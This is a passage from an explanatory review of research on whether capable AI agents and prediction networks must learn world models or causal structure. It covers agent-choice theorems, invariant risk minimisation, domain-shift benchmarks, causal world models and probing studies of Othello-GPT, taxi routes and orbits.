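Now suppose the robot only gets goals that it must achieve with its next action. If there are two buttons and it has to open the door at once, it needs to know which button works more often, but not how often either one works. An observer who sees it press the green button can't tell whether that button works 90 per cent of the time or 1 per cent.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind don't narrow down the value of any single transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be equally good. The agent's choices are therefore consistent with an environment where that probability has any value from 0 to 1.

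The agent's choices still carry information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an observer learns from a single optimal policy. The observer starts by treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. The agent maximises one reward function, which gives each state a value. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ deterministic policies without memory, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives the observer log₂(5²⁰) bits, or about 46. In general, the number of bits is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

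The shares are equal because swapping the effects of two actions in a given state turns an environment where the first is best into one where the second is best. Ties have zero probability. The result holds for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward. It also holds whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed time, discounts later ones or maximises their long-run average. It holds even for an agent that looks only one step ahead, provided the agent might start in any state.

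So the policy of an agent with only immediate goals can contain 46 bits of information about its environment, although it doesn't determine any single transition probability. The bits specify which action is best in each state. An environment of this size has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits is very little, and recovering the full model takes many goals. The result also covers only perfect agents that see the whole state and never choose actions at random. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a slightly worse policy would contain.

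### Average performance and random choices

The theorem on many goals also requires a limited failure rate on every goal up to a given depth, which real agents can't achieve. It covers only deterministic policies, whereas many trained agents choose at random between actions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) removes both restrictions. The observer sets goals like the one with the door, and the agent's regret only has to be low on average.

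The proof depends on how much a wrong choice lowers the agent's success rate. Suppose the better of two predictions comes true 90 per cent of the time. An agent that picks the worse one with probability w loses a share of about 0.89w of the best possible success rate. If its regret on such bets is 5 per cent of that rate, it chooses wrongly at most about 6 per cent of the time, so its choices are reliable evidence of which prediction is more likely. If the better prediction comes true only 55 per cent of the time, an agent with the same regret could choose wrongly more than a quarter of the time. But near-even bets matter less for the estimate, because they are rare when the observer tries many values of k.

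According to Nayebi, the transition probabilities that the observer recovers are the effects of interventions, provided nothing hidden influences both the choice of action and the outcome. They are not enough to answer counterfactual questions unless the environment is deterministic. For example, the two wirings in which lamp X drives lamp Y differ only in their counterfactuals, so an agent can do equally well without knowing which one it faces.

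### Agents that cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must know when it can't see the whole state. In that case, the observer can't recover the environment's full workings, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. The agent needs to be able to predict what it will observe after a given series of actions.

A simple bet on an observation doesn't reveal even that probability, because an agent that thinks the door has a 60 per cent chance of opening makes the same bet as one that thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. Nayebi proves that even all possible bets together can fail to reveal the probabilities, by constructing two environments where the best bets are the same but the probabilities differ. An observer can instead let the agent choose between betting on the door and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The observer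 raises that chance until the agent switches to the lottery, which happens at the probability the agent gives to the door opening. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error in this estimate is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1 per cent raises this limit to 0.15. The mixtures of interventions that revealed the gambler's beliefs worked in much the same way.

An agent with a limited view also needs a memory. Suppose two past experiences end with the same observation, but the door has a 90 per cent chance of opening after one and a 10 per cent chance after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them has to bet the same way after both. Nayebi's theorem implies that its average regret on the two is at least 44 per cent of the best possible success rate.

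In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents that face several versions of an environment without being told which one they are in. If any near-optimal agent must pass through the same state in two versions, but the good actions there differ, its memory in that state must also differ between the versions.

They illustrate this with a small game called ForkWorld. The agent walks along a corridor to a fork and has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, as its goal specifies. In half of the episodes the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying one of them at the fork. After training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier that tried to tell from the agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped:

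| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy, first visit to the fork | Classifier accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 48% | 50% |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 75% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, sees states and its own actions | 78% | 48% | 100% |

An agent without memory could succeed half the time by always choosing the same arm, but conflicting feedback during training kept this one from settling on either. An agent without memory that was told about the controls always succeeded. A recurrent agent that was also told about them succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, so the recurrent agents probably fail more because they are hard to train than because the controls are hidden.

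Strictly speaking, the theorem on memory doesn't apply to ForkWorld. It compares the agent with the best policy for each version, which makes the correct turn at once. No agent can come close enough to that standard in both versions, because the corridor gives no clue about the controls. The game still shows the basic mechanism, since the difference between the versions appears in the agent's memory as soon as the agent has evidence of it.

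Yamin and colleagues also prove that if an agent's memory is good enough to estimate how well the agent would do on suitable test goals, a decoder can approximately reconstruct from it what each action would do next. In ForkWorld, a decoder for the first recurrent network mispredicted the next state at the fork 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common outcome. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than guessing.

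### Why new goals require less causal knowledge

Pursuing new goals in a familiar environment takes less causal knowledge than coping with changes to it. Suppose an agent can act on the lamp machine only by pulling a lever, which resets the lamps at random with the same four frequencies as in the original records. Those four frequencies are the whole world model, and they are all the agent needs to plan for two lit lamps, one lit lamp or any sequence of such results. It doesn't have to know whether X drives Y or Y drives X.

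If someone forces X on, the agent does need to know the wiring, because the chance that Y is lit then depends on it. Richens and colleagues use the same kind of example, with two variables that change together, to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. They suggest that agents may have a counterpart of Pearl's hierarchy, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

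The difference depends on what the agent can do. If it also had an action that forced X on, that action's transition probabilities would show which lamp controls the other. An agent that can pursue many goals therefore has to know the effects of its own actions, but not of changes that only others can make.

Like the theorem on changed environments, this theorem doesn't rule out learning the necessary knowledge through prediction. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiments learned it that way, by fitting their world models to records of random actions.

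### Recoverable or represented?

Like the theorem on changed environments, this one concerns only what an observer can recover from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues concede part of this objection, saying that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

The result about a single optimal policy illustrates the objection. A broken switch that takes the same action in all 20 states follows the best policy in one out of every 5²⁰ environments. An observer who learned that this policy was the best one here would gain the full 46 bits, but the switch has no knowledge of the environment. The information comes from the observer's knowledge that the policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues accordingly make no claim about the form of any model inside the agent.

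An agent might serve many goals using only a table that lists the right first move for each one. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 presses, there are 50 values of k to try for each probability, or 100,000 goals in all. Someone could find the right first move for every goal by trial and error and write it down without estimating any probabilities. An observer could then recover the world model from the table, though the table would be useless for any goal it didn't list.

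The proof needs only goals of this limited kind, so it can't rule out such a table. But no table could hold the answers for an agent that could handle *every* goal. A single sub-goal may name any set of the 100 pairs of state and action, which allows about 10³⁰ sub-goals before the agent has to combine any. The agent would have to calculate its answers from something much more compact. I think this makes an internal model far more likely, though the calculation could take many forms. Nobody can test an agent on more than a tiny fraction of these goals, however. Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its tasks never test.

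Richens and colleagues add that a neural network's activations, the values its units take as it processes an input, must encode the world model, because they determine the network's policy. This is true only of the activations for many goals taken together, because each goal produces one choice and the procedure combines thousands of them. When the robot raises its left arm, its activations need to contain only the information required for that one choice.

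The results about memory are less open to the objection. A system with the same internal state, observation and goal behaves the same way. If it reliably turns the correct way at the fork in both versions of ForkWorld, its memory must differ between them, and that difference must affect what it does. The agent holds and uses this information, but in ForkWorld it is a single yes-or-no fact. Nayebi shows that agents facing a mixture of conditions need lasting internal variables that track those conditions, and compares these variables to emotions. The comparison adds little, because one stored bit for "controls swapped" would meet the theorem's requirement.

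An agent may also know more than its choices reveal. A system with an accurate world model but a poor planner would fail at many long goals, and an observer who estimated the transition probabilities from its choices could get them wrong. The observer might still find the model by examining the system's internal states.

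## Do predictors that use only causes transfer better?

If the critics are right, a predictor that uses only the causes of its target should do better after a shift than one that uses every available correlation. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* states a theorem that a predictor built on causal features has the lowest possible worst-case error however the environments vary, and that any predictor using a spurious feature does worse in at least one environment. But the proof assumes that the mechanism behind the target never changes, and it treats any feature with a stable link to the target as causal. If the target were a disease that produced the same rash in every environment, the rash would count as a cause of the disease.

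In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt state a more careful version of the claim before testing it. Suppose the data include all the direct causes of the target, and a shift can change the features by any amount but can't change how the target depends on its causes. Then the predictor that uses only those causes has the smallest worst-case error. This guarantee covers only the worst shift, so another predictor could still have lower error on every mild one.

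### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, is a method for finding the causes of a target Y by comparing environments. It requires a list of measured variables and data from at least two environments, with each example labelled by environment. For every subset of the variables, a statistical test checks whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments. The method returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the mechanism behind Y is the same in all environments, the set of Y's direct causes passes, so apart from errors in the tests, every variable the method returns is a direct cause.

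Suppose that in the earlier system, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, only the variance of X₁ differs between two environments. It is 10 in one and 20 in the other, while the noise in Y has variance 10 and the noise in X₂ has variance 1 in both. X₁ passes because Y is X₁ plus the same noise in both environments. X₂ alone fails because the best estimate of Y is 20/21 of X₂ in one environment and 30/31 in the other. The two variables together also pass because the mechanisms for Y and X₂ stay the same. The empty subset fails because the variance of Y changes. X₁ is the only variable in both passing subsets, so the method returns X₁.

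The method is very cautious. If the environments hardly differ, even the empty subset passes, so the method returns nothing. It also returns nothing if the noise in Y changes, as it did in the original version of the example, because then every subset fails.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the cows and camels, is meant for data such as images, where a network has to build the useful variables itself. It again needs examples labelled by environment. The network has two parts: Φ turns an input into features, and a final layer w turns the features into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

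minimise the average of Rₑ over all environments, provided that w is the best final layer for Φ in each environment separately.

This is difficult to solve exactly, so in practice the training procedure minimises

the average over environments of Rₑ + λ × ‖gradient of Rₑ with respect to w‖².

The gradient is zero when no small change to the final layer would lower the loss in that environment, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The result is a single predictor for all environments.

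In Coloured MNIST, the odds that colour indicates the correct label are 4 to 1 in the first training set and 9 to 1 in the second, so no single final layer that uses colour is best for both. For shape, the odds are 3 to 1 in both. Arjovsky and colleagues reported a test accuracy of 66.9 per cent for their method, compared with 17.1 per cent for empirical risk minimisation.

The objective is less strict than invariant causal prediction because it requires only that the *average* of Y given the features stays the same, so X₁ satisfies it even when the noise in Y changes. A later variant, risk extrapolation (REx), penalises differences in loss between environments. In the original version of the example, it would penalise X₁, whose error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

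### How many environments are enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments the method needs. In their model, some features relate to the label the same way in every environment, while d others relate to it in ways that change between environments. They assume unlimited data from each of E training environments, so any failure comes from the objective.

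In the linear case, the method finds the best predictor based on the stable features if E is greater than d, but otherwise its solution relies on unstable features. When E is d or less, some predictor that uses only unstable features even has a lower training error than the best stable one.

A case with two environments and two unstable features shows why. Suppose a system has to tell cows from camels and scores the background of each photograph for greenness and brightness. Each score varies around its average with a variance of 1:

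| | Greenness, average for cows / camels | Brightness, average for cows / camels | Sum, average for cows / camels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training set | +3 / −3 | +1 / −1 | +4 / −4 |
| Second training set | +1 / −1 | +3 / −3 | +4 / −4 |
| Test set | −3 / +3 | −1 / +1 | −4 / +4 |

Neither score has a stable relation to the label in training, but their sum does. The sum also correctly identifies 99.8 per cent of the animals in both training sets, so a method that selects stable and accurate features will use it. In the test set, the same rule misidentifies 99.8 per cent of the animals. A third training environment would usually show that the sum is unstable, because a combination of d features that looks stable in E environments has to satisfy E equations with d unknowns. But a photograph has far more background features than a dataset has environments, so other misleading combinations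 can still look stable.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* also claims that invariant risk minimisation recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result shows that this condition can be hard to meet.

Non-linear models, such as neural networks, raise a further problem because they can follow different rules in different regions of the input space. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a non-linear predictor can nearly optimise the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the best stable predictor on the training distribution, yet fail elsewhere. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives the same answers on nearly all inputs as a predictor trained in the ordinary way. If the unstable correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof does not establish how often training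 finds such a predictor. The same results hold for REx and other variants.

### Tests on natural shifts

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object. A method trains on all but one domain, and its score is its accuracy on the remaining one. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned ordinary training as carefully as the methods designed to transfer to new domains, none of those methods beat it by more than about one percentage point on average. As Nastl and Hardt note, Gardner and colleagues found much the same for tabular data in 2023.

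These results could mean that the methods fail to find the causes. Nastl and Hardt therefore selected the causes themselves. They used 16 tasks on tabular data, such as predicting whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or will die in hospital. Each dataset has natural domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. For diabetes, this left four of the 25 features: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A broader selection of 17 "arguably causal" features also included obesity and diet, which diabetes may affect in turn. They listed high blood pressure and heart disease separately as effects.

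In all 16 tasks, the best model trained on every feature was more accurate than the best models trained only on causes, in both the original domain and the new one. Adding the effects of the target to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new domain. On the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them, invariant risk minimisation and REx usually did no better than standard models trained on the selected causes. Invariant causal prediction did not find a better set of causes than the researchers' broader selection. The findings held when the researchers tested for possible misclassification of single features.

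Some of the differences are small. In the diabetes task, all the accuracies in the new domain are around 83 per cent. Unsurprisingly, a model does better with all 7,491 features of the hospital-mortality data than with the five that count as causal. But accuracy also fell less between domains for the models with all the features, which we would not expect from the argument.

### Why effects can be as useful as causes

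This is partly because natural shifts are often mild. In the earlier example with X₁ and X₂, the best predictor from both variables had an error of about 0.94, compared with 15 for X₁ alone. If a shift makes X₂ a noisier effect of Y and changes nothing else, the predictor that uses both variables still has the lower error until the variance of the noise in X₂ reaches 17, up from 1 in training. Nastl and Hardt also found in their own simulations that causal features predicted better only after a strong shift.

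A predictor that uses only recorded causes may also be less stable than one that uses non-causal variables as well, if an unrecorded cause differs between domains. For example, education and marital status presumably affect diabetes through diet, stress and physiology, which surveys record badly or not at all.

For example, suppose a disease affects 20 per cent of people in one city and 40 per cent in another, because the second city has worse pollution, which nobody measured. The recorded causes are so weak that a predictor trained on them in the first city classifies everybody as healthy. It is right 80 per cent of the time there and 60 per cent in the second city. In both cities, 80 per cent of sick people and 10 per cent of healthy people have a certain symptom. A predictor that uses only the symptom is right 88 per cent of the time in the first city and 86 per cent in the second. Unlike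 the recorded causes, the symptom is more common where the pollution is worse, because it is an effect of the disease.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a similar explanation of Nastl and Hardt's results. It points out that the relation to the target changed between domains for several of the "causal" features and stayed stable for some non-causal ones. It criticises the study for not testing stability before choosing the features, and concludes that the assumptions of the causal argument failed in these data. Nastl and Hardt don't claim to have refuted the theory, but they think its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, and that its supporters should now produce real datasets where causal methods succeed.

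Testing features for stability is sensible, but a method that keeps every stable feature and drops every unstable one will keep some effects and may drop some causes. Any success it has is therefore not evidence that predictors using only causes transfer better.

A feature can also be stable in one sense but not another. The chance of the symptom given the disease is the same in both cities, but the chance of the disease given the symptom rises from 67 to 84 per cent between them. Invariant risk minimisation requires the second probability to be stable, so it would penalise the symptom, which is the most useful feature in the example.

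*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three causal structures that require incompatible kinds of stability, and enforcing the wrong kind discards predictive information. Its method measures how badly a set of features violates each kind, and gradually puts more weight on the one it can satisfy while still predicting well. The paper reports the best accuracy so far on three of the DomainBed datasets. The method must assume that the training environments differ in enough ways to tell the three structures apart, which is again a condition on the data.

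### What averages hide

The advantage of using all the features fits a broader pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues measured the accuracy of many image models on their original distribution and after a range of shifts. Models that were more accurate before a shift were usually also more accurate after it, and on many datasets the two accuracies lay close to a line. This held across different architectures, amounts of training data and training times. The correlation was weaker on some datasets, including one of tissue images from several hospitals, so improving accuracy on the original distribution may not always be the best way to prepare for a shift.

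Coloured MNIST is an artificial exception in which the networks that did best in training did worst in the test. Teney and colleagues (2022) showed that accuracy before and after a shift can also be inversely related in real datasets. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models they chose to compare.

An average over many shifts can also hide failures on the ones that matter most. Suppose colour predicts the label with 85 per cent accuracy in 19 of 20 test environments and with 10 per cent accuracy in the last, where the correlation reverses. The colour rule averages 81 per cent and beats a shape rule that scores 75 per cent everywhere, but the shape rule is much better for anyone who deploys the system in the last environment.

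Rosenfeld and colleagues stress that invariance methods are designed for the worst case, and that empirical risk minimisation already does well on average across environments. Average scores on benchmarks such as DomainBed therefore can't refute a worst-case guarantee. They do suggest that such reversals have been uncommon in the data researchers have collected, and that methods meant to handle them have often failed to improve on empirical risk minimisation. The average is probably the right measure for a film recommender, but a medical system that is wrong about nearly everyone in one of 20 hospitals is unacceptable even if it works well in the other 19.

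The best-known gain in robustness came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million images and their captions, without a causal method. CLIP scored 76.2 per cent on the standard ImageNet photographs, the same as an older network trained only on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2 per cent and the older network 25.2 per cent. Fang and colleagues (2022) compared five possible reasons for the gain: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the training objective. They found the variety of the training data was the main cause and the other four contributed little or nothing.

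This gives qualified support to the defenders of correlational learning. A sketch is not a new kind of image for a model trained on many sketches. Varied training data can therefore make a model robust by reducing the number of unfamiliar environments, without improving its performance in those that remain unfamiliar. The difference may not matter to someone using an image classifier, provided the training data cover the kinds of images it will be given.

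### Do causal models adapt faster?

A causal model might also be quicker to relearn after a shift. Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that the true causal model adapts to an intervention faster than any other, because it only has to change the mechanism that the intervention altered. They proposed using adaptation speed to discover which variable is the cause. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues tested the conjecture in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2021) for two variables, where X causes Y and each can take K values.

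One study compared two models that fit the original data perfectly. The causal model stores the distribution of X and the rule from X to Y. The anticausal model stores the distribution of Y and the rule from Y back to X. After an intervention, both models learn from new examples by gradient descent. Their learning speed depends mainly on how far their parameters have to move, measured on a logarithmic scale.

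The conjecture is right if the intervention changes the cause. The causal model then has to update K parameters, while the anticausal model has to update K² + K. When K = 20, that is 20 parameters compared with 420. Le Priol and colleagues prove that the squared distance is at least K times as large for the anticausal model.

The lamp machine with the loose contact shows the difference on a small scale. If X is on 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, the causal model has one number to correct and the anticausal model has three:

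| | Before the change | X is on 80% of the time | Y is cut off from X and on 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model: chance that X is on | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Causal model: chance that Y is on if X is on / off | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Anticausal model: chance that Y is on | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Anticausal model: chance that X is on if Y is on / off | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.94 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
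| Squared distance in log-odds, causal / anticausal | – | 1.9 / 4.4 | 13.5 / 8.7 |

The last column shows an intervention on the effect, Y. Here the anticausal model, though wrong, needs to change less. The causal model has to learn separately, for X on and for X off, that Y is now on 90 per cent of the time. The anticausal model learns this once, and also learns that Y no longer helps predict X.

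In experiments with K = 20, Le Priol and colleagues found that the anticausal model adapted faster after interventions on the effect when they drew the original mechanisms from a uniform distribution. The causal model was still faster over an even mix of interventions on cause and effect. With sparser mechanisms, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after interventions on the effect. So relearning a single altered mechanism can take longer than relearning a whole anticausal model. The analysis covers only pairs of variables, so it doesn't show how often this happens in larger systems.

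### Adding causal structure to world models

An ordinary world model can learn the effects of actions from suitable records, but an agent may also need to predict the effects of actions it has never tried. Madapathi (2026) argues in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that causal structure should help most with untried actions. If each variable has its own mechanism, the model can predict the effect of setting two variables at once, even if the records only show one being set at a time.

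Madapathi tested this on seven artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables. A planner simulated six possible actions three steps ahead, rejected those it expected to be unsafe, and chose among the rest. One model learned a separate mechanism for each observed variable and a sparse graph of which variables affect which. Three other models had no such structure. On the scale in the table, 0 stands for the safety record of a planner with the true equations, and 1 for that of a planner that expects no action to have any effect:

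| Planner's model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal structure over the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal structure over learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In this comparison, the planner overwrote the variable that an action sets instead of leaving the model to predict it, which alone removed a large part of the disadvantage of the models without structure. The structured model still predicted the next three steps more accurately in all 396 paired comparisons, and it found exactly the right graph in all 15 runs with 10 variables. Its safety advantage was clearest for pairs of actions, which never occurred in training. For single actions in the smaller systems, the difference was within the noise.

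When the model had to learn its own variables from the observations, it did worse with the same structure than with no structure. Training did not ensure that the third learned variable corresponded to the third observed one, so the model applied an intervention to the wrong variable. This is a serious problem for systems that work from images or text, where nobody supplies the variables.

Some explicitly causal ingredients made little difference. The model did about as well when it had to learn from data that an action fixes a variable's value (0.26) as when the do-operator was built in (0.25). Records of what would have happened under a different action helped the structured model only in the larger systems, and didn't help the unstructured models. Madapathi withdrew the main claim of an earlier version, a 36-fold improvement in safety, because the model had learned an empty graph in every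 run and could pass the test without predicting any indirect effects. The new systems are small and artificial, and they match the structured model's assumptions, so they are close to a best case for it.

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave image-based world models an added module that organises their learned variables into a causal graph. During training, they used the simulator's true state, where available, to tie those variables to real quantities. They tested the module with eight world models in each of four environments. In the test, they changed something in a scene, such as an object's position, and had the model pick the resulting image from a set of candidates.

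In a simulation of three bodies under gravity, one model's success rate rose from 11 to 41 per cent. Across all 32 combinations of model and environment, the success rate rose in 21, fell in 10 and stayed the same in one. Ordinary predictions sometimes became much worse. In a simulated chemistry task, for example, one model's accuracy when predicting ten steps ahead fell from 78 to 25 per cent.

Ding and colleagues also changed one part of their procedure at a time in the gravity simulation. On the altered scenes, the original model scored 11.5 per cent and the full procedure scored 31.0 per cent. Without the causal module, the procedure still scored 27.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the other changes to training.

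## Do networks trained to predict learn the process behind their data?

An agent's choices can be enough to work out a model of its environment, but they do not show whether anything inside the agent works like that model. To find out, researchers have trained networks only to predict sequences and then checked what the networks learned. The sequences usually come from a source the researchers know completely, such as a board game or a street map, so that they can compare what the network learned with the actual rules or streets.

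One way to test a network is to train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to infer the state of the process from the network's activations, such as where the pieces are on a board or which street corner a route has reached. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To check, researchers can edit the activations until the probe's output changes to a different state, and see whether the network's predictions change to match. They can also leave the network unchanged and alter the task. For example, a network that has learned a city's streets should be able to route around a closed road, while one that has learned only common routes may not.

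### Reading and editing a game board

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of games. Each transcript listed only the squares played, in order, and the network had to predict the next one. The training data didn't include the rules or describe the board.

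The main version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because a network retrained on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences it had never seen.

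The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the seventh of the network's eight layers. Its error on an untrained network was 26.2 per cent, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training. But a probe's success also depends on how the researcher describes the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and got different results when it labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by colour.

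Editing the network's activations gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues altered them so that the probe's output changed for one square, for example from a white disc to a black one, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network therefore almost always applied the rules correctly, even to boards that could not have appeared in its training data.

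This kind of evidence would count against Pearl's view that language models contain no causal model, although Othello is far simpler than anything he had in mind. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the study to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, and that matching the models' features to it without labelled examples was up to 99 per cent accurate.

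### A street map that fails on detours

Predicting legal moves can be a weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A player may drop a disc into any column until its 1,000 spaces are filled, so a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would name a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

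The main experiment used the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Given the start and destination of a route, transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learned to predict the next direction, such as north or east. One network trained on the shortest routes between the points, and another on random walks through the streets.

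In one test of the networks' maps, the researchers compared two different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. The legal ways to continue from there are identical, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes. In another test, they replaced some of the network's directions with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour, and counted how many routes still reached the destination legally.

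| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next direction is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same continuations allowed after both routes | 10% | 50% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of directions replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% replaced | 0% | 97% |
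| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 74% |

Under normal conditions, 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. When 1 per cent of directions were replaced, its success rate fell by 30 percentage points. The routes in its training data averaged only about 40 directions, so the replacements would have put a detour into about a third of routes at most, and the network must have failed on most of those. The probe could usually recover the taxi's location from the network's activations, but this information did not help the network once it had left its usual routes.

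Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from each network's directions, adding a false street only when a direction couldn't be followed on the real map. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct directions, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

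Still, "incoherent" describes the first network better than the second, which handled detours almost perfectly until detours made up more than half of the directions. The test with two routes is also very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations and counted a failure if the network allowed even one of them after one route but not after the other. A score of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the network's directions were wrong.

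The same study tested language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it judged further statements consistently across the two sets in only 21 per cent of cases. The other models scored between 8 and 53 per cent on this test.

### Orbits without gravity

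Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained those shapes with his law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

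The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that already calculated something like this force should need few examples. For the planets of our own solar system, it received the true force at 1 per cent of the positions, and its predictions for the rest were poor. After further training on thousands of simulated systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five different samples gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all.

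Not knowing the masses doesn't explain the network's failure. The network could not work out a planet's mass, m₁, from its path, because that mass hardly affects the path around a much heavier sun. A comparison model that recovered Newton's law from the same number of examples did receive the true masses. But the researchers gave the network two known force values for each simulated orbit they tested, and only the distance changes along an orbit, so the network didn't need the masses to predict the other forces. In the test on our solar system, they also scaled the forces so that the masses made no difference.

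They found a similar gap in Othello. They gave networks 100 examples of an arbitrary yes-or-no label that depended only on the board, then checked whether the networks gave the same answer for two game transcripts that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained networks tended to confuse boards that differed but allowed the same next moves. Yet learning to predict moves had taught the transformer something useful about the board, because it could learn to tell whether black or white had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained transformer.

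The editing experiment tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board to predict legal moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks rely on the board when they learn something new from a few examples. A network may do the first without the second, so the two results don't contradict each other.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. The network started training with no information about which intervals were adjacent, and it learned this only roughly. Its internal map blurred a circular orbit into a cloud, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

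Liu and colleagues instead used exact coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. When the network received the last 100 positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it received only the last two, the probe read the force better than the ellipse, accounting for about 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force. Two positions are enough in principle because they show where the planet is and how it is moving.

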